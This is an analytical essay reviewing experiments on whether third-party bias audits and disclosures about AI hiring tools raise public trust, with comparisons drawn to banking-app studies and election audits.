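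Audits also compete with other ways of earning trust. In *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho (2025) asked people to judge descriptions of invented AI companies that varied in five ways. Trust depended most on whether the company explained its technology clearly and acted on public feedback. Following national or international standards instead of an internal code also helped. The quality of the training data mattered less, and the researchers suggest that participants assumed the technology worked well enough. The descriptions left out certification, so the results concern external standards, not audits. Still, if people take data quality for granted, they are unlikely to notice when an auditor has not checked it.

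### An audit or an explanation?

The experiments closest to New York's law used job adverts. In a project funded by Penn State's Page Center, Xiong and Kim showed people adverts from a fictitious company that used AI in hiring (*Communicating with job candidates about the ethical use of AI*). Some adverts said that a third party audited the company's use of AI. Others offered candidates information about how it used AI. Both policies come from the city's rules, but the adverts presented them as voluntary.

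Across three online experiments, adverts that included such information produced more trust and better opinions of the company than adverts that mentioned AI alone. Which policy worked better depended on what else the advert discussed:

| Effect of AI mentioned in the advert | Policy that people responded to better |
|---|---|
| how fast the company hires | third-party audit |
| how much unconscious bias there is in hiring | sharing information with candidates |

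When the advert mentioned bias, sharing information led to more trust in the company, more favourable attitudes and more willingness to recommend it to friends than a bias audit did, even though bias is what the audit is supposed to test. Xiong and Kim conclude that applicants are largely sceptical that AI can reduce hiring bias, even when a third party audits it. Another possible reason is that a mention of bias makes people want to judge for themselves, which they can't do if they are told only that an audit exists.

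None of the policies included an audit result. An advert that gave the selection rates and linked to the full report would combine an audit with information, and might do better than either alone. New York employers do not have to choose between the two, because the law requires both an audit and a notice to candidates.

### When reassurance backfires

A company can lose trust by claiming too much. The University of Kansas' *Job applicants suspicious of AI, so less said the better, research shows* (2025) describes an experiment in which Cameron Piercy and Rebecca Baumler had nearly 250 people complete an online job application, then accepted or rejected them. They told each participant that the decision came from a hiring manager, an algorithm, or a manager using an algorithm. This information alone made no clear difference to how fair participants thought the decision was.

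Some participants also read that the decision-maker had already made 1,000 decisions and was known to be unbiased. Compared with no assurance, this made the process seem fairer when a manager had decided, with or without an algorithm, but less fair when the algorithm had decided alone.

No auditor endorsed that claim, so the experiment does not show that audits backfire. Nearly 250 people is also a small sample to divide among so many combinations. But an employer that summarised an audit as "our AI is free of bias" would be making almost the same claim, which no audit can establish. A more defensible notice would state which groups the auditor compared, what the gaps were, and where to find the full report.

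Piercy advises companies to say as little as possible about their use of AI, "whether or not that is the just thing to do". Xiong and Kim recommend the opposite. Their findings are easier to reconcile than their advice because the studies tested different messages. Xiong and Kim's adverts described what the company did, while the claim in Piercy's Kansas study was that the algorithm was fair. Piercy also found that people responded well when they were given a reason for the decision, such as a qualification they lacked.

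### What happens when the news is bad

An audit can deserve trust and still reduce trust in the system it examines. Draws, Szlávik and colleagues (2021), in *Disparate Impact Diminishes Consumer Trust Even for Advantaged Users*, told 489 people about an invented banking app that gave financial advice. Customers who used it saw their balances grow by 20% a year on average, against 10% for everyone else. Participants rated the app, then saw separate figures for men and women and rated it again. The overall average was the same in all four versions:

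| Version | Growth for men using the app | Growth for women using the app | Participants no longer willing to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 20% | 20% | 1 of 124 (1%) |
| Little bias | 25% | 15% | 9 of 121 (7%) |
| Strong bias | 30% | 10% | 23 of 121 (19%) |
| Extreme bias | 35% | 5% | 16 of 122 (13%) |

Trust tended to fall as the gap grew, but the drop was clearly larger than in the version without bias only in the extreme version, where women would have done better without the app.

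Men recognised that the biased app would still benefit them, but their trust did not fall detectably less than women's. A further statistical comparison gave moderate support, about 3.6 to 1, for an equal fall over an unequal one. If the same holds in hiring, employers can't assume that publishing a disparity will upset only the applicants it disadvantages.

The public may also react less strongly than an auditor would. In the version with little bias, women gained 0.6 times as much as men, but this did not reduce trust by a statistically significant amount. A hiring tool with an impact ratio of 0.6 would be well below the four-fifths threshold. The comparison is loose because returns on savings are not selection rates, but it suggests that regulators should not rely on bad publicity to punish every disparity that matters.

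These results give employers another reason to keep a bad audit private, even though an audit that lowers public trust in a biased tool has worked as intended. This conflict matters most where publication is optional or easy to avoid, because applicants then see mostly good results and have reason to discount them. If every employer had to publish, applicants could take a good result more seriously. An employer that found a gap could also publish what it changed and the new ratios, though Draws and colleagues did not test whether a correction restores trust.

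#### Labels can outweigh the figures

The wording of an audit can affect trust more than the numbers in it. *My Model is Unfair, Do People Even Care?* (Gaba, Kaufman and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments with more than 1,500 people, most of whom chose repeatedly between two AI models that would invest their money. Typically, one model earned the same return for men and women (e.g. 50%), while the other earned more on average but favoured one sex (e.g. 40% for men and 80% for women). These choices are closer to real behaviour than answers on a trust scale.

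People chose the fair model more often when they read the returns as text than when they saw a bar chart. In another experiment, participants were less likely to choose a model that the researchers had labelled as biased, even when it was the fairer of the two.

This is direct evidence that people can base their trust on a label even when it is wrong. The experiment tested a warning rather than a seal of approval, but a mistaken "pass" could plausibly mislead people in the same way. An auditor who publishes a one-word verdict therefore has to be especially sure of it, and should report the selection rates beside it.

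### A comparison with election audits

Election officials must decide how to publish audits that find errors, and their experience suggests that small errors need not destroy confidence. In the working draft *What Effect do Audits Have on Voter Confidence?*, Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues (2023) surveyed 2,000 Americans about audits that recount a sample of ballots.

In the first experiment, one group learned only that a Democrat had won a presidential election. A second group, also told that an audit had confirmed the result, showed no detectable difference in confidence. Two other groups were also told that the recount differed from the original total, by 0.02% for one group and 1% for the other. Both were slightly more confident that the right candidate had won, but not that the election was secure or that officials had counted votes as intended. The researchers made nine such comparisons,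 and neither of the two positive results would remain statistically significant after correcting for that number.

The second experiment was more informative. Participants saw pairs of counties whose audits differed at random in several ways, and chose the county with the more reliable result:

- **Publication** had the largest effect. Confidence was highest when officials posted the audit's results publicly and lowest when they kept them secret.
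- **The size of the audit** mattered too. People preferred a recount of 10% of ballots to one of 1%.
- **An outside contractor** inspired more confidence than state or local election officials.
- **The number of errors** had no consistent effect, whether the audit found 0, 10 or 100 miscounted ballots.

When participants rated each county separately, the effects of publication and audit size remained clear. The overall preference for outsiders also hid a party split, with Republicans and independents strongly preferring contractors and Democrats trusting them less. Jaffe and colleagues link this to Arizona and Wisconsin, where Republican legislators had hired outsiders to review the 2020 vote and Democrats attacked the reviews as partisan. An outside AI auditor could lose one side's trust in the same way if people thought a political ally had chosen it.

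The finding on publication probably applies to bias audits too, since it agrees with the results on job adverts and invented AI companies. The finding on errors applies only in part. In the election experiments, the audit confirmed the winner despite some miscounted ballots. The nearest equivalent in a bias audit is a low impact ratio for a group of four people, which the auditor can explain as quite possibly due to chance. An impact ratio of 0.6 among thousands of applicants would be more like discovering that the wrong candidate had won, which these experiments did not test.

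### Before and after an audit law

None of these studies measured public trust before and after a real audit law took effect. Xiong and Kim write that it is "largely unknown" what the public thinks of New York's rules, or whether people trust employers more for following them.

A simple before-and-after poll in the city would probably not have shown whether the audits raised trust. The Cornell search found that only 18 of 391 employers had posted an audit. If reading an audit raised trust by nine points, as the Swiss label did, and every applicant read every published audit, average trust across the 391 employers would have risen by about 0.4 points. If ratings varied as much as in the Swiss survey, a pollster would need to survey more than 80,000 people before the law and as many again after it to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise. News about AI could easily change trust by more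 than that between the polls, so the pollster would also need to survey a similar city without such a law for comparison.

A randomised experiment with real audit reports would be much cheaper. Using New York's published audits, researchers could show some job seekers a report with small gaps, others a report with large gaps, and the rest no report, then record who applied. They could also vary whether the report named an auditor the employer had chosen or one the city had assigned. If applicants responded to the size of the gaps and not just to the presence of a report, the audits would be building trust in employers that deserved it.
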